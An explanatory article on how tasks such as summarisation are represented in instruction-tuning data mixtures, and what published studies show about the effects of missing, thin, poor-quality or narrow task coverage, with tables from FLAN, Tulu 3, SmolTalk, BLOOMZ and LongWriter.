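# Which tasks go into instruction-tuning data, and what happens when some are missing

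## What is instruction tuning, and what goes into its data?

Instruction tuning, which many researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a stage of training that teaches a language model to answer a request instead of continuing the text. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on pairs of requests and good responses. The pairs cover tasks such as answering questions, translating, writing code and summarising documents. Developers decide which tasks to include and how many examples each one gets, and those decisions affect what the finished model does well. Summarisation is a useful example because most users eventually need it, but some of the largest open collections of training pairs have no category for it.

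Before instruction tuning, a developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text, training it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is called a base model. It has been trained to produce plausible continuations, so it treats a request as more text to continue. The experiments in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) began with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. When Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the sentence "The dog runs." and told it to translate the sentence into French, it wrote that the dog runs after the cat.

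People can get a base model to do a task by writing a prompt that looks like text the answer would normally follow. For example, Retkowski (2023) notes in *The Current State of Summarization* that one can get a summary by putting "TL;DR:" after the article. Instruction tuning removes the need for such tricks and takes little computation compared with pretraining. Wei and colleagues used fewer than 2% as many training steps for it as for pretraining. They named the tuned model FLAN, and people now use the name for the data as well.

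### The loss on a single summary

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, divide a training example into an instruction, an optional input and an output. Here is an invented one. The instruction is "Summarise this notice in one sentence." The input is the notice:

> The Harbour Street library will close on Monday 3 March while contractors replace its boiler. Borrowers can return books at the town hall, and the library will charge no late fees that week. It reopens on Monday 10 March.

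The output, or response, is a summary that a person might have written:

> Harbour Street library closes for a week from 3 March for a new boiler; return books to the town hall.

Write *x* for the instruction and the input together, and *y*₁, …, *y*_T for the tokens of the response. The training loss on this example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where *p*_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the reference response once it has read the request and the earlier tokens of that response. This quantity is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gives "Harbour" a probability of 0.5 as the opening token, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the sum down, which means making the reference response more probable.

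The loss is summed over the response only, so the model reads the notice but is not trained to predict it. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained their model T0 this way in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examples contractors wrote for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, averaged 437 tokens per prompt and 38 per response. On data like these, a response-only loss scores fewer than one token in ten.

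The formula doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate or keeps the right facts. The model learns what counts as a good summary from the reference responses, whatever their quality.

For a whole training run, developers average the loss over many datasets:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here *w*_k is the share of training examples that come from dataset *D*_k. If every summarisation dataset has a share of zero, no term in the loss concerns summaries. How the model responds to a request for a summary must then come from pretraining or from transfer, which is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on another. Because the inner sum runs over the tokens in each response, a family of short responses can also have a smaller part in the loss than its share of the examples suggests.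 A worked solution to a math problem may run to hundreds of tokens, and a one-sentence summary to twenty.

### From one example to a mixture

Examples come in datasets, each usually built by one team for one purpose. SAMSum, for instance, pairs chat conversations with short summaries. Datasets for the same kind of task form a task family, which some papers call a cluster or a category. SAMSum belongs to the summarisation family, as does XSum, a set of news articles with summaries. The mixture is the set of datasets used in one instruction-tuning run, together with the share of each. Coverage is the extent to which a mixture contains enough good examples of the tasks the model is meant to perform. A coverage gap is a task, a type of input or a form of output for which the mixture has no examples or too few good ones.

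Task families are less clearly defined than datasets. Sanh and colleagues call the categorisation of language tasks "fuzzy" and group datasets by task format, since the underlying skill is hard to isolate. Wei and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity in their own clusters. Their summarisation family includes AG News, a collection of news items better known as a test of topic classification. In the InstructGPT scheme, a request to translate a sentence into Spanish counts as rewriting, because none of the ten categories is translation. Another corpus, BELLE, has separate categories for translation, math and code, and Firefly has 23 categories, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). "Please summarize what Linkedin does" is a summarisation request if a passage about the company comes with it, and an ordinary question otherwise. Any figure for the share of summarisation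 therefore depends on how the categories are defined.

Counting by dataset also has the problem that one dataset can produce examples of different tasks. Developers turn a dataset into requests with templates, which are sentences with slots for the data, and some templates reverse the task. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by turning a sentiment dataset into requests to write a film review. Sanh and colleagues also kept templates that ask for a document given its summary, so some examples made from a summarisation dataset ask for long pieces of writing.

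### Four sources of examples

Academic datasets were the first large source of instruction-tuning data. Researchers had already built hundreds of benchmarks with inputs and reference answers, and templates turned them into usable examples. Sanh and colleagues put out an open call, and 36 contributors at 24 institutions wrote the templates that became the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. The result is large, cheap to produce and well documented, but it is closer to what researchers can score automatically than to what users ask for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect by tuning one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, on FLAN and another on T0's data, using about a million examples each. Human judges compared each with a copy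 tuned on roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by OpenAI's labelers, and preferred the FLAN version 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. The test requests came from OpenAI's customers, which favours data made for those customers, but this is the relevant comparison for a developer with such customers.

Other corpora consist of examples that people wrote specifically for instruction tuning. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,011 records in Dolly, according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). Before OpenAI had a log of instructions to draw on, it had contractors invent tasks and write requests based on the uses people named when they joined the waiting list for its service. Writing examples by hand is slow, so these datasets stay small, and they cover only what the writers thought of or were told to include.

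Requests from users contain the wording and messiness of real use. OpenAI took prompts from its public testing interface, removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 from any one user. WildChat, an open collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models, gives researchers outside the company similar data. Such logs reflect who used the service and what those people already believed it could do.

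The last source is synthetic data, which are examples written by a language model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used them heavily for its open Tulu 3 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that a model asked many times for new problems tends to repeat itself, so the team gave it about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people and asked for a problem that suited each. This produced about 220,000 math problems, 35,000 programming tasks and 29,980 requests with checkable constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs. Developers choose which skills their synthetic data cover, and the institute focused on math, code, precise instructions and safety.

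Requests from real users are often paired with responses from a model, so a single example can mix sources. Developers replace those responses as models improve. For OLMo 3, a later model family from the same institute, the team replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

### How much of each corpus is summarisation

The table shows what the developers and the surveys report for six well-known corpora. Percentages of datasets can't be compared directly with percentages of examples, and only one corpus has a published figure for the share of individual requests.

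| Corpus | Contents | Summarisation | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN 2021 | 62 academic datasets in 12 families | 11 of the 62 datasets (18%); no share of examples published | Wei and colleagues |
| P3 | 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets | 5 datasets in the part that trained T0; no share published | Sanh and colleagues |
| InstructGPT request log | Prompts from customers and labelers, in 10 categories | 4.2% of prompts | Ouyang and colleagues |
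| Dolly | 15,011 human-written records in 8 categories | One of the 8 categories; no share published | *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* |
| Tulu 3 SFT mixture | 939,344 prompts from 19 sources | No category; no share published | *Tulu 3* |
| Dolci Instruct SFT (OLMo 3) | 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources | No category; no share published | *Olmo 3* |

The 4.2% figure is decent evidence of how often OpenAI's early customers wanted summaries, but weak evidence of how many summaries InstructGPT saw during instruction tuning. OpenAI's contractors measured it on the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, a separate network that learned to predict which of several responses people would prefer. Customers wrote 80% of the training prompts in that set, whereas labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts in the instruction-tuning set. Annotators also marked 27.4% of the instruction-tuning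 prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt, as a summary should, compared with 19.4% of the reward-model prompts.

Summarisation accounts for 18% of FLAN's datasets and probably a similar share of its training examples, because FLAN's sampling rule gives a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000, so the large datasets count about equally. That is much higher than summarisation's 4.2% share of customers' requests. The academic corpora contain so much summarisation because researchers had many summarisation benchmarks available.

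It is harder to tell which tasks are in the Allen Institute's open mixtures. Their tables list every source and its number of prompts, which is far more than most developers disclose, but the categories are broad ones such as math, coding, safety and "precise instruction following". Summarization has no category of its own, so it can appear only within broader sources, such as user conversations from WildChat or the sample from FLAN's enlarged successor, which Tulu 3 lists under knowledge recall. The FLAN sample shows how a task family's share can shrink without anyone removing the family. Tulu 3 used 89,982 FLAN prompts, or 9.6% of its mixture. Dolci used 89,981, but they made up only 4.2% because the team had added hundreds of thousands of prompts for tool use, logic puzzles and other reasoning.

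Automatic labelling gives a second view of Tulu 3. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had a language model assign each example to one of twelve categories. Math came to 36% and coding to 15%, which agrees with the sums one gets from Tulu 3's own table. Information seeking took another 25%, and editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together took about 10%. They report no figure for summarisation. (SmolTalk, an open mixture with a summarisation subset of its own, is an exception to the general neglect.)

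No comparable table exists for the leading commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues note that most of the data behind these models remains closed, and that even open projects are often vague about how they built their mixtures. Claims about the effects of a missing task therefore rest mostly on open models and older ones, and may not apply to systems whose developers have added the task without disclosing it.

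### Four kinds of gap

A task family can be missing entirely. P3 excluded programming languages and every natural language except English, so T0's training included no translation or coding. The BigScience project later extended P3 to 46 languages and added more tasks, including translation (*BLOOM*, 2022). Complete absence is the easiest gap to define, but it is apparently not the usual one for summarisation, since Retkowski found that task in most of the instruction datasets of the time.

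More often a family is thin, meaning it has too few examples for the model to do the task well. Thinness can be measured by the family's share of the data, which sets its weight in the loss, or by its number of distinct examples, which sets how much variety the model sees. A developer who repeats the same few hundred summaries can raise the share without adding any variety. In Dolci, the FLAN prompts kept their variety but lost more than half their share when the rest of the mixture was enlarged. Neither measure has a known threshold that holds for all tasks and models.

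Counting the examples for each task doesn't measure their quality, so a dataset of poor summaries would still appear in the tables as full coverage of summarization. Because training rewards a model for imitating its examples, a model trained on bad summaries learns to write bad summaries. Retkowski cites a study in which people judged the output of instruction-tuned models to be better than the reference summaries in a standard news dataset, and reports that Google's engineers named low-quality summaries in the data as a problem when they built automatic summaries into Google Docs.

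Finally, a task family may be present only in a narrow form. FLAN is the clearest case. It has eleven summarisation datasets, but Wei and colleagues cut every input at 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, and most summarisation datasets have longer inputs on average. They left summarisation out of their evaluation for this reason. T0 had the same limit. InstructGPT accepted longer inputs, but half of the summarisation prompts in its log were 284 tokens or shorter. A model can be trained on thousands of such examples without ever having to summarise a long report.

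A task family can also be narrow in genre, language and form of exchange. For summarization, six of FLAN's eleven datasets are news, as are four of the five that trained T0, and Dolly's summaries are of Wikipedia text. FLAN uses only the English part of WikiLingua, and 95% of Tulu 3's examples are in English. About 95% of Tulu 3's examples consist of one request and one response, which leaves little practice at the follow-up requests people often make after reading a summary, such as asking for a shorter version or more detail on one point.

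Instruction tuning is seldom the last stage of training. Developers also have to choose which tasks to cover in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and in reinforcement learning, where it receives a score for each answer it produces. OLMo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning stage used general chat, math and code.

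## What happens to summarisation when the data hold little of it?

The simplest test would be to tune two copies of one base model on the same mixture, with the summaries removed for one copy, and have people judge the summaries each copy writes. Most published evidence is less direct. Researchers have compared finished models whose training differed in several ways at once, or have added summaries to a model's training and measured the gain. Their results are fairly good evidence about what happens when the data cover summarisation narrowly, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the data leave it out entirely.

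### Tuning and size in news summaries

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate summaries written by ten language models. These included three sizes of GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned models that OpenAI offered alongside them, so one can compare the effects of tuning and size. The articles came from two standard datasets, with 100 from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, which uses BBC news. Three paid raters marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The zero-shot prompt contained only the article and a request for a summary, while the five-shot prompt also contained five short articles with their reference summaries.

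The table gives the share of faithful summaries, then coherence, then relevance.

| System | Condition | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 76% / 2.65 / 3.50 | 80% / 2.78 / 3.52 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | Zero-shot | 88% / 4.02 / 4.26 | 81% / 3.90 / 3.87 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | Zero-shot | 99% / 4.15 / 4.60 | 97% / 4.41 / 4.28 |
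| GPT-3, 175 billion | Five-shot | 99% / 3.95 / 4.34 | 69% / 4.69 / 4.03 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | Five-shot | 98% / 4.13 / 4.49 | 77% / 4.83 / 4.33 |
| Pegasus, trained on each dataset | No examples | 97% / 3.93 / 4.38 | 57% / 4.73 / 3.85 |
| The datasets' own references | | 84% / 3.20 / 3.94 | 37% / 4.13 / 3.00 |

With no examples to follow, the largest GPT-3 did badly. It often ignored the request, and its coherence on CNN/Daily Mail averaged 2.65. The smallest instruction-tuned model, about 500 times smaller, averaged 4.02. Among the tuned models, going from 350 million to 175 billion parameters added only 0.13 points of coherence, although it raised the share of faithful summaries from 88% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mattered more than size.

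One article in the study was about a handbag on sale for £140,000. GPT-3 wrote a passable paragraph about it, though it wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, and then added a question asking for the article's main idea. A base model could plausibly do this because such questions often follow passages in school exercises. Any instruction tuning that taught the model to answer and stop might prevent this, even without summaries in the data. The five-shot results support this explanation. GPT-3's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles were then faithful 99% of the time and their coherence rose to 3.95, so it could already write a decent news summary when the prompt made the task clear.

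The study is therefore strong evidence that instruction tuning helps summarisation, but weak evidence about the effect of summarisation data. OpenAI's tuning data probably included some summaries, since summarisation made up 4.2% of the requests in its log. But the data also included thousands of other requests, so comparing tuned with untuned models doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries.

### Poor references and three explanations

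The references in the two news datasets were poor examples of the task. CNN/Daily Mail uses the bullet points that the two outlets print with their stories. XSum uses the bold sentence that opens a BBC article and removes it from the text, so a reference can contain facts missing from the rest of the article. Raters judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful, compared with 97% of the zero-shot summaries from the largest tuned model. That model's figure fell to 77% when its prompt included five of the references. The figure was 57% for Pegasus, an older summarisation model trained on XSum's references.

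Datasets of this kind are also a common source of summaries for general mixtures. Retkowski notes, for example, that T0's training data included CNN/Daily Mail. The two datasets contain hundreds of thousands of summaries, so a mixture that uses them can include many weak references.

Better references are expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 per summary to summarise 100 of the articles, with three writers to each article. Raters judged 93% of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the datasets' references, and gave them 4.39 for coherence, compared with 3.59. The largest tuned model did about as well as the writers, and in blind comparisons readers preferred its summaries about as often as theirs. At $4 each, a training set of 10,000 summaries would cost $40,000.

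The paper offers three possible explanations for the tuned models' success, each with different consequences for someone planning a mixture. OpenAI may have had better summaries in its data than the public datasets contain. If so, a model tuned on a mixture without good summaries would be noticeably worse at summarising, and adding XSum would not help much.

The training algorithm may also explain the result. OpenAI trained some of its models on people's preferences between responses as well as on responses that people had written, and people don't always write the kind of summary they like to read. One of the freelancers paraphrased heavily when writing summaries, but preferred the model's summary in 57% of the pairs they judged, although the model copied much more from the article. If preference training explains the result, a developer should look for the gap in the preference data as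 well as in the instruction-tuning data.

The last possible explanation is multi-task learning. Training on related tasks such as question answering and rewriting may have improved summaries too. If so, leaving summarisation out of a broad mixture might do little harm.

Separating these explanations would require retraining the same base model several times and changing one factor each time. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for GPT-3 with the company's tuning data, which were private. Zhang and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI had trained the models from the model names in its programming interface. They left all three explanations as hypotheses.

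### Conversations, with and without matching data

Work on summarising conversations gives a better view of what task data do, because researchers knew which datasets some of the models had seen. Most of it relies on an automatic score called ROUGE, which measures how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

$$P=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the model's summary}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

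If a model writes "The library will close for a week" for the library notice in the previous section, five of its seven words occur in the 20-word reference. *P* is therefore 0.71, *R* is 0.25 and *F*₁ is 0.37, which papers often write as 37. "Close" doesn't count as a match because the reference has "closes".

*Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2023) compares general instruction-tuned models with specialised ones on three datasets. SAMSum consists of chats between friends, DialogSum of everyday conversations, and TODSum of conversations with a practical goal, whose summaries follow a template. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, which Google tuned on FLAN's enlarged successor, were trained on SAMSum but not on the other two. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca was trained on synthetic instructions that included few dialogue summaries. BART, a much smaller and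 older model, was trained on each dataset separately. The table gives ROUGE-1 *F*₁ scores.

| Model | SAMSum | DialogSum | TODSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 28.2 | 25.5 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 32.7 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 52.6 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | 53.3 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| BART | 53.0 | 47.3 | 73.1 |
| InstructDS | 55.3 | 47.8 | 89.3 |

Flan-T5-XXL and BART score almost the same on SAMSum, which both had trained on. Flan-T5-XXL is 8 points behind on DialogSum, which only BART had trained on, and 34 points behind on TODSum. Its training data included many summaries, some of them of conversations, but it still fell well behind BART on conversations from other sources.

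Wang and colleagues built InstructDS to close the gap by training Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples. The training data combined examples from the three datasets, synthetic examples with instructions to summarise one point, and extra copies with instructions to write a summary of a particular length. The paper gives no score for Flan-T5-XL before this training, but the next smaller and next larger models in the family scored 38.8 and 39.3 on DialogSum, so the gain there was about 9 points.

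DREAM, a test of questions about conversations, allows a closer before-and-after comparison. The paper treats each question as a request for a summary on one point. InstructDS answered 57.8% correctly without any DREAM data and 65.9% after the team added DREAM's training examples, passing ChatGPT's 60.8%. Responses are scored by which of three possible answers they most resemble, so copying a dataset's style should matter less here than it does for ROUGE.

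For ordinary summaries, scores depend heavily on style. ChatGPT scored low on SAMSum mostly because its summaries were long. They contained 70% of the words in the references, but only 22% of their own words matched. When the request specified the reference's length, the score rose from 32.7 to 40.8. Volunteers who rated summaries of 30 of the chats gave ChatGPT 4.52 out of 5 for faithfulness, higher than human-written summaries (4.34) or those by InstructDS (4.13), but only 2.77 for conciseness. Alpaca did poorly on ROUGE and also had the lowest human ratings for faithfulness and fluency, so style alone doesn't explain its low score. It's hard to tell how much of the weakness is due to its share of summaries, because Alpaca differs from the Flan models in many other ways.

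Other studies found the same mismatch between ROUGE scores and readers' judgements. Retkowski describes work in which an instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored below specialised models on automatic measures but clearly beat them in human judgements. On XSum, Zhang and colleagues found that a common version of ROUGE correlated slightly negatively with faithfulness, as expected when the reference summaries are themselves unfaithful. Part of what models gain from matching data is therefore the habit of writing summaries in that dataset's length and style, which a developer may well want, rather than a better understanding of the conversation.

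Training on summaries from a different setting helps much less. In *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models*, Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues (2023) further trained models that already had general instruction tuning on MeetingBank, which contains transcripts of American city council meetings. They then tested the models on SAMSum and DialogSum. These are ROUGE-1 scores on a scale of 100.

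| Model | SAMSum before | SAMSum after | DialogSum before | DialogSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 42 | 43 | 22 | 23 |
| Flan-T5-base | 46 | 47 | 31 | 32 |
| Flan-T5-large | 44 | 46 | 29 | 30 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 48 | 49 | 37 | 38 |
| Llama-7b-chat | 18 | 18 | 21 | 21 |

The Flan models gained a point or two, and Llama-7b-chat gained nothing. Human raters slightly preferred the new summaries from the two smallest Flan models. Council meetings and chats between friends share little beyond having several speakers, so the small gain is unsurprising. The result suggests that a developer can't fix a gap in one kind of summary by adding just any summaries.

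The same scores also suggest that the benefit of task data can be narrow. Flan-T5-small, a tiny model whose training data included SAMSum, scored 42 on that dataset, twice as much as Falcon-7b-instruct, a far larger general model. Both scored 22 on DialogSum, which was not in Flan-T5-small's training data. Flan-T5-small had apparently learned SAMSum rather than dialogue summarisation in general. The larger Flan models kept more of their advantage on DialogSum.

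Small differences in these studies deserve caution, because the wording of the request also affects the scores. Manuvinakurike and colleagues tried six wordings and found significant differences between them. They reported a score of 18 for Alpaca on SAMSum, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 28. That 10-point gap is larger than most of the gains from added data.

### How SmolLM2 got its summaries

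Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has described how it added summaries to a general mixture. The base version of its 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, compared well with other base models of about that size. But Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report in *SmolLM2* that after instruction tuning on public datasets such as MagPie-Pro and OpenHermes 2.5, the model fell behind the tuned versions of its rivals, Llama 3.2 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, so they built their own mixture, SmolTalk.

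The largest part of SmolTalk is a set of synthetic conversations called MagPie-Ultra. The team added three sets to train particular skills: obeying detailed constraints, rewriting texts and summarising them. To make the summarisation set, they took short descriptions of imaginary people, as the Tulu 3 team had done for its math problems, and had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes to match. The same model then summarised those texts. This produced about a million summaries, of which the team put 101,000 into SmolTalk, about 9% of its 1.1 million examples. The set avoids the defects of XSum's references, but it consists of everyday messages and posts, so it doesn't obviously train a model to summarise reports or long meetings.

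To measure the effect, the team tuned the base model once on MagPie-Ultra alone and once on MagPie-Ultra with all three new sets. The clearest gain was on IFEval, where the score rose from 35.5 to 48.2. IFEval checks whether a response obeys constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. Most other scores barely changed, but the score on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, fell from 24.3 to 19.9.

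The gain on IFEval most likely came from the set of 36,000 requests with constraints like those in IFEval, rather than from the summaries. The team added all three sets together, so the published scores don't show how much the summaries contributed.

The team also didn't report how well the finished model summarises. Its main comparison with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 covers eleven benchmarks, none of which tests summarisation. One tests rewriting, on which SmolLM2 scored 44.9, Llama 39.2 and Qwen 46.9. The appendices add results for each tuning dataset on six benchmarks and two tests of long inputs, but no score for summaries. The case is good evidence that an experienced team thought the public data needed more summaries, but it can't show whether the team was right. Researchers often leave summarisation out of their evaluations. Retkowski observed in 2023 that as general models improved, researchers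 tested them less often on summarisation and more on question answering and reasoning.

### Taking summarisation out

Wei and colleagues never measured what the summarisation datasets contributed to FLAN, because they left summarisation out of their evaluation. For each task family they did evaluate, they tuned a separate model and left that family out of its training.

*Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that removed summary writing from a mixture. The researchers tuned Alpaca on several tasks about conversations, then repeated the tuning with one task missing each time. Removing summary writing noticeably harmed the model's understanding of conversations, though removing a task about identifying the right person in a summary did more harm. The researchers were not studying how well the model summarised. The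 result suggests that practice at summarising helps a model understand what it reads, which is a reason to include summaries even in a mixture for other purposes.

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) came closest to a removal test in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They continued pretraining LLaMA, an open base model, on biomedical, financial and legal texts, each followed by a few tasks that a program had extracted from it. They dropped one type of task at a time, and performance on summarisation fell when the summarisation tasks were missing. This is the expected result, but the "summaries" in the training data were mostly poor substitutes for real ones. The program used each text's title as its summary, and also asked for the topic of single sentences. The experiment also tested continued pretraining in a specialised field, where the mixture is much less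 varied than in general instruction tuning.

More recent studies use better methods or newer models, but they answer different questions. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) used 751 tuning runs to measure how tasks affect a withheld task, but none of its eight task types was summarisation. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) reports that better-chosen data raised a 14-billion-parameter model's reward for financial summaries from 3.77 to 4.12, and that adding synthetic data raised it to 4.20, but every version of the model was trained on summaries.

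The case for including summaries is strongest when a developer wants summaries of a particular kind. Flan-T5 did well on the conversations it had trained on and much worse on others, and InstructDS gained a lot from matching examples. There is also good evidence that bad examples do harm, since even five of XSum's references in a prompt made a capable model less faithful. There is little evidence that a large and varied mixture needs a summarisation family at all. GPT-3 could summarise news after seeing five examples, and it remains unclear whether multi-task training explains how well its tuned versions summarise. Most of the models in these studies also date from 2022 or 2023, and later models, with far more varied training, may depend less on any one family.

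SmolTalk would suit the missing experiment because its summaries are in a separate subset and both the data and the base model are public. Researchers would train the base model once on the original data and once with the 101,000 summaries replaced by an equal number of other examples, so that training time stayed the same. They would also search the remaining conversations for stray requests for summaries. Human readers would then need to judge the faithfulness and relevance of both models' summaries of several kinds of document, because a change in style or length could lower ROUGE scores without any loss of skill.

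## Which other gaps in the data have weakened models?

To test how training data affects answer length, researchers tuned one base model several times, left the longest answers out of the data, and measured how much the model could still write. No one has yet run a similar experiment for summarisation. The effects of other gaps are harder to separate from everything else that changed, but in several cases someone noticed a weakness, added the missing examples and tested the model again.

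### Short answers from short examples

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter base model that the BigScience project pretrained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tuned it on xP3, the project's multilingual extension of P3, to produce BLOOMZ. Most tasks in xP3 call for an answer of one sentence or less.

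The team tracked two groups of tasks during training. Accuracy on language understanding tasks kept rising. For translation and summarisation, they used BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a reference text. BLEU jumped at the start of tuning and then fell, a decline that a developer tracking only the understanding tasks would have missed.

Coding results show the effects of both a missing task family and short answers. HumanEval is a test in which a model completes Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

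| Model | Code in the tuning data | One attempt | Best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Not tuned | 15.5% | 55.5% |
| BLOOMZ | Yes | 12.1% | 48.4% |
| BLOOMZ-P3 | None | 6.1% | 18.7% |

BLOOMZ-P3 is BLOOM tuned for the same number of steps as BLOOMZ, but on P3, which has no code. It scored well under half of what BLOOM did. Adding code to the mixture prevented most of that loss, though BLOOMZ still did worse than BLOOM. BLOOMZ's solutions averaged 144 characters, against 247 for BLOOM, and almost never included comments. The code answers in xP3 averaged 531 characters, so BLOOMZ's shorter solutions probably came from training on the other tasks.

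To fix the problem, the team experimented with a 7.1-billion-parameter version tuned for 13 billion tokens. They tested it on translating legal documents between English and French, where the reference translations averaged 1,965 characters.

| Change | BLEU | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 122 |
| Stop tuning after 6 billion tokens | 0.00 | 155 |
| Add long tasks, as 10% of the data | 0.06 | 136 |
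| Give long answers more weight | 0.06 | 364 |
| Force at least 768 tokens | 9.05 | 3,072 |

The last change, which involved no training, prevented the model from producing its end-of-answer marker until it had written 768 tokens. The resulting BLEU score of 9 is still poor, but the tuned model could evidently translate more than it normally did. Adding long tasks, the obvious way to fill the gap, achieved very little.

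One reason may be how the team calculated the loss. They divided each answer's loss by its length, so that a one-word label counted as much as a long translation. Write ℓ for the loss on one token, *N* for the number of answers in a batch and *T*ᵢ for the length of answer *i*. The two common ways to average are

$$L_{\text{answer}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t},\qquad L_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

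If a batch contains a one-token label and a 999-token essay, each supplies half of the weight under the first formula, while the essay supplies 99.9% under the second. Switching to equal weight for every token (the "more weight" row in the table) tripled the length of the answers but lowered accuracy on the understanding tasks by 10%, so the team didn't use it for the released models. They stopped tuning early, kept the added long tasks and advised users to force a minimum length.

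### The 2,000-word ceiling

By 2024, models could read very long documents but wrote fairly short ones. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for pieces of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. More than 1% of the user requests in WildChat explicitly asked for longer pieces than that.

Bai and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tuning data, in which answers over 2,000 words are rare. They took 180,000 of the chat examples that GLM-4-9B's developers had used for instruction tuning. They made three training sets from these examples, removing all answers above a different length limit for each, and tuned a copy of the GLM-4-9B base model on each set.

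| Longest answer allowed in the data | Share of the data kept | Longest output after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The two larger sets differ by only 1.9% of the data, or roughly 3,400 examples, yet the model's longest outputs were twice as long with the larger one. Output length was still limited even though the base model had seen much longer texts in pretraining.

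Filling the gap required long answers that no available model would write in one go. The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, plan each answer paragraph by paragraph, then write the paragraphs in order with the earlier ones in its prompt. This produced LongWriter-6k, a set of 6,000 answers, most of them between 2,000 and 10,000 words long. They were mixed with the 180,000 general examples and made up about 3% of the combined data.

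The test was a set of 120 writing requests, each with a stated length. If a request asks for *l* words and the model writes a smaller number *l*′, the length score is

$$S = 100\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{l/l'-1}{2}\right)$$

A model asked for 10,000 words scores 50 if it writes 5,000 and zero if it writes 2,000. The table gives average scores on the longer requests.

| Added to the 180,000 general examples | 2,000 to 4,000 words | 4,000 to 20,000 words |
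|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7 | 0 |
| LongWriter-6k | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| 6,000 long pretraining texts with generated instructions | 18.1 | 0 |

Scores on requests for under 500 words stayed the same, so the model had not simply become wordy. Its average quality score rose from 77.1 to 82.3, although GPT-4o, which judged the quality, had also written the new training answers. The model's maximum output length was now between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues again attribute this limit to the data, since fewer than 100 of the examples reached 20,000 words.

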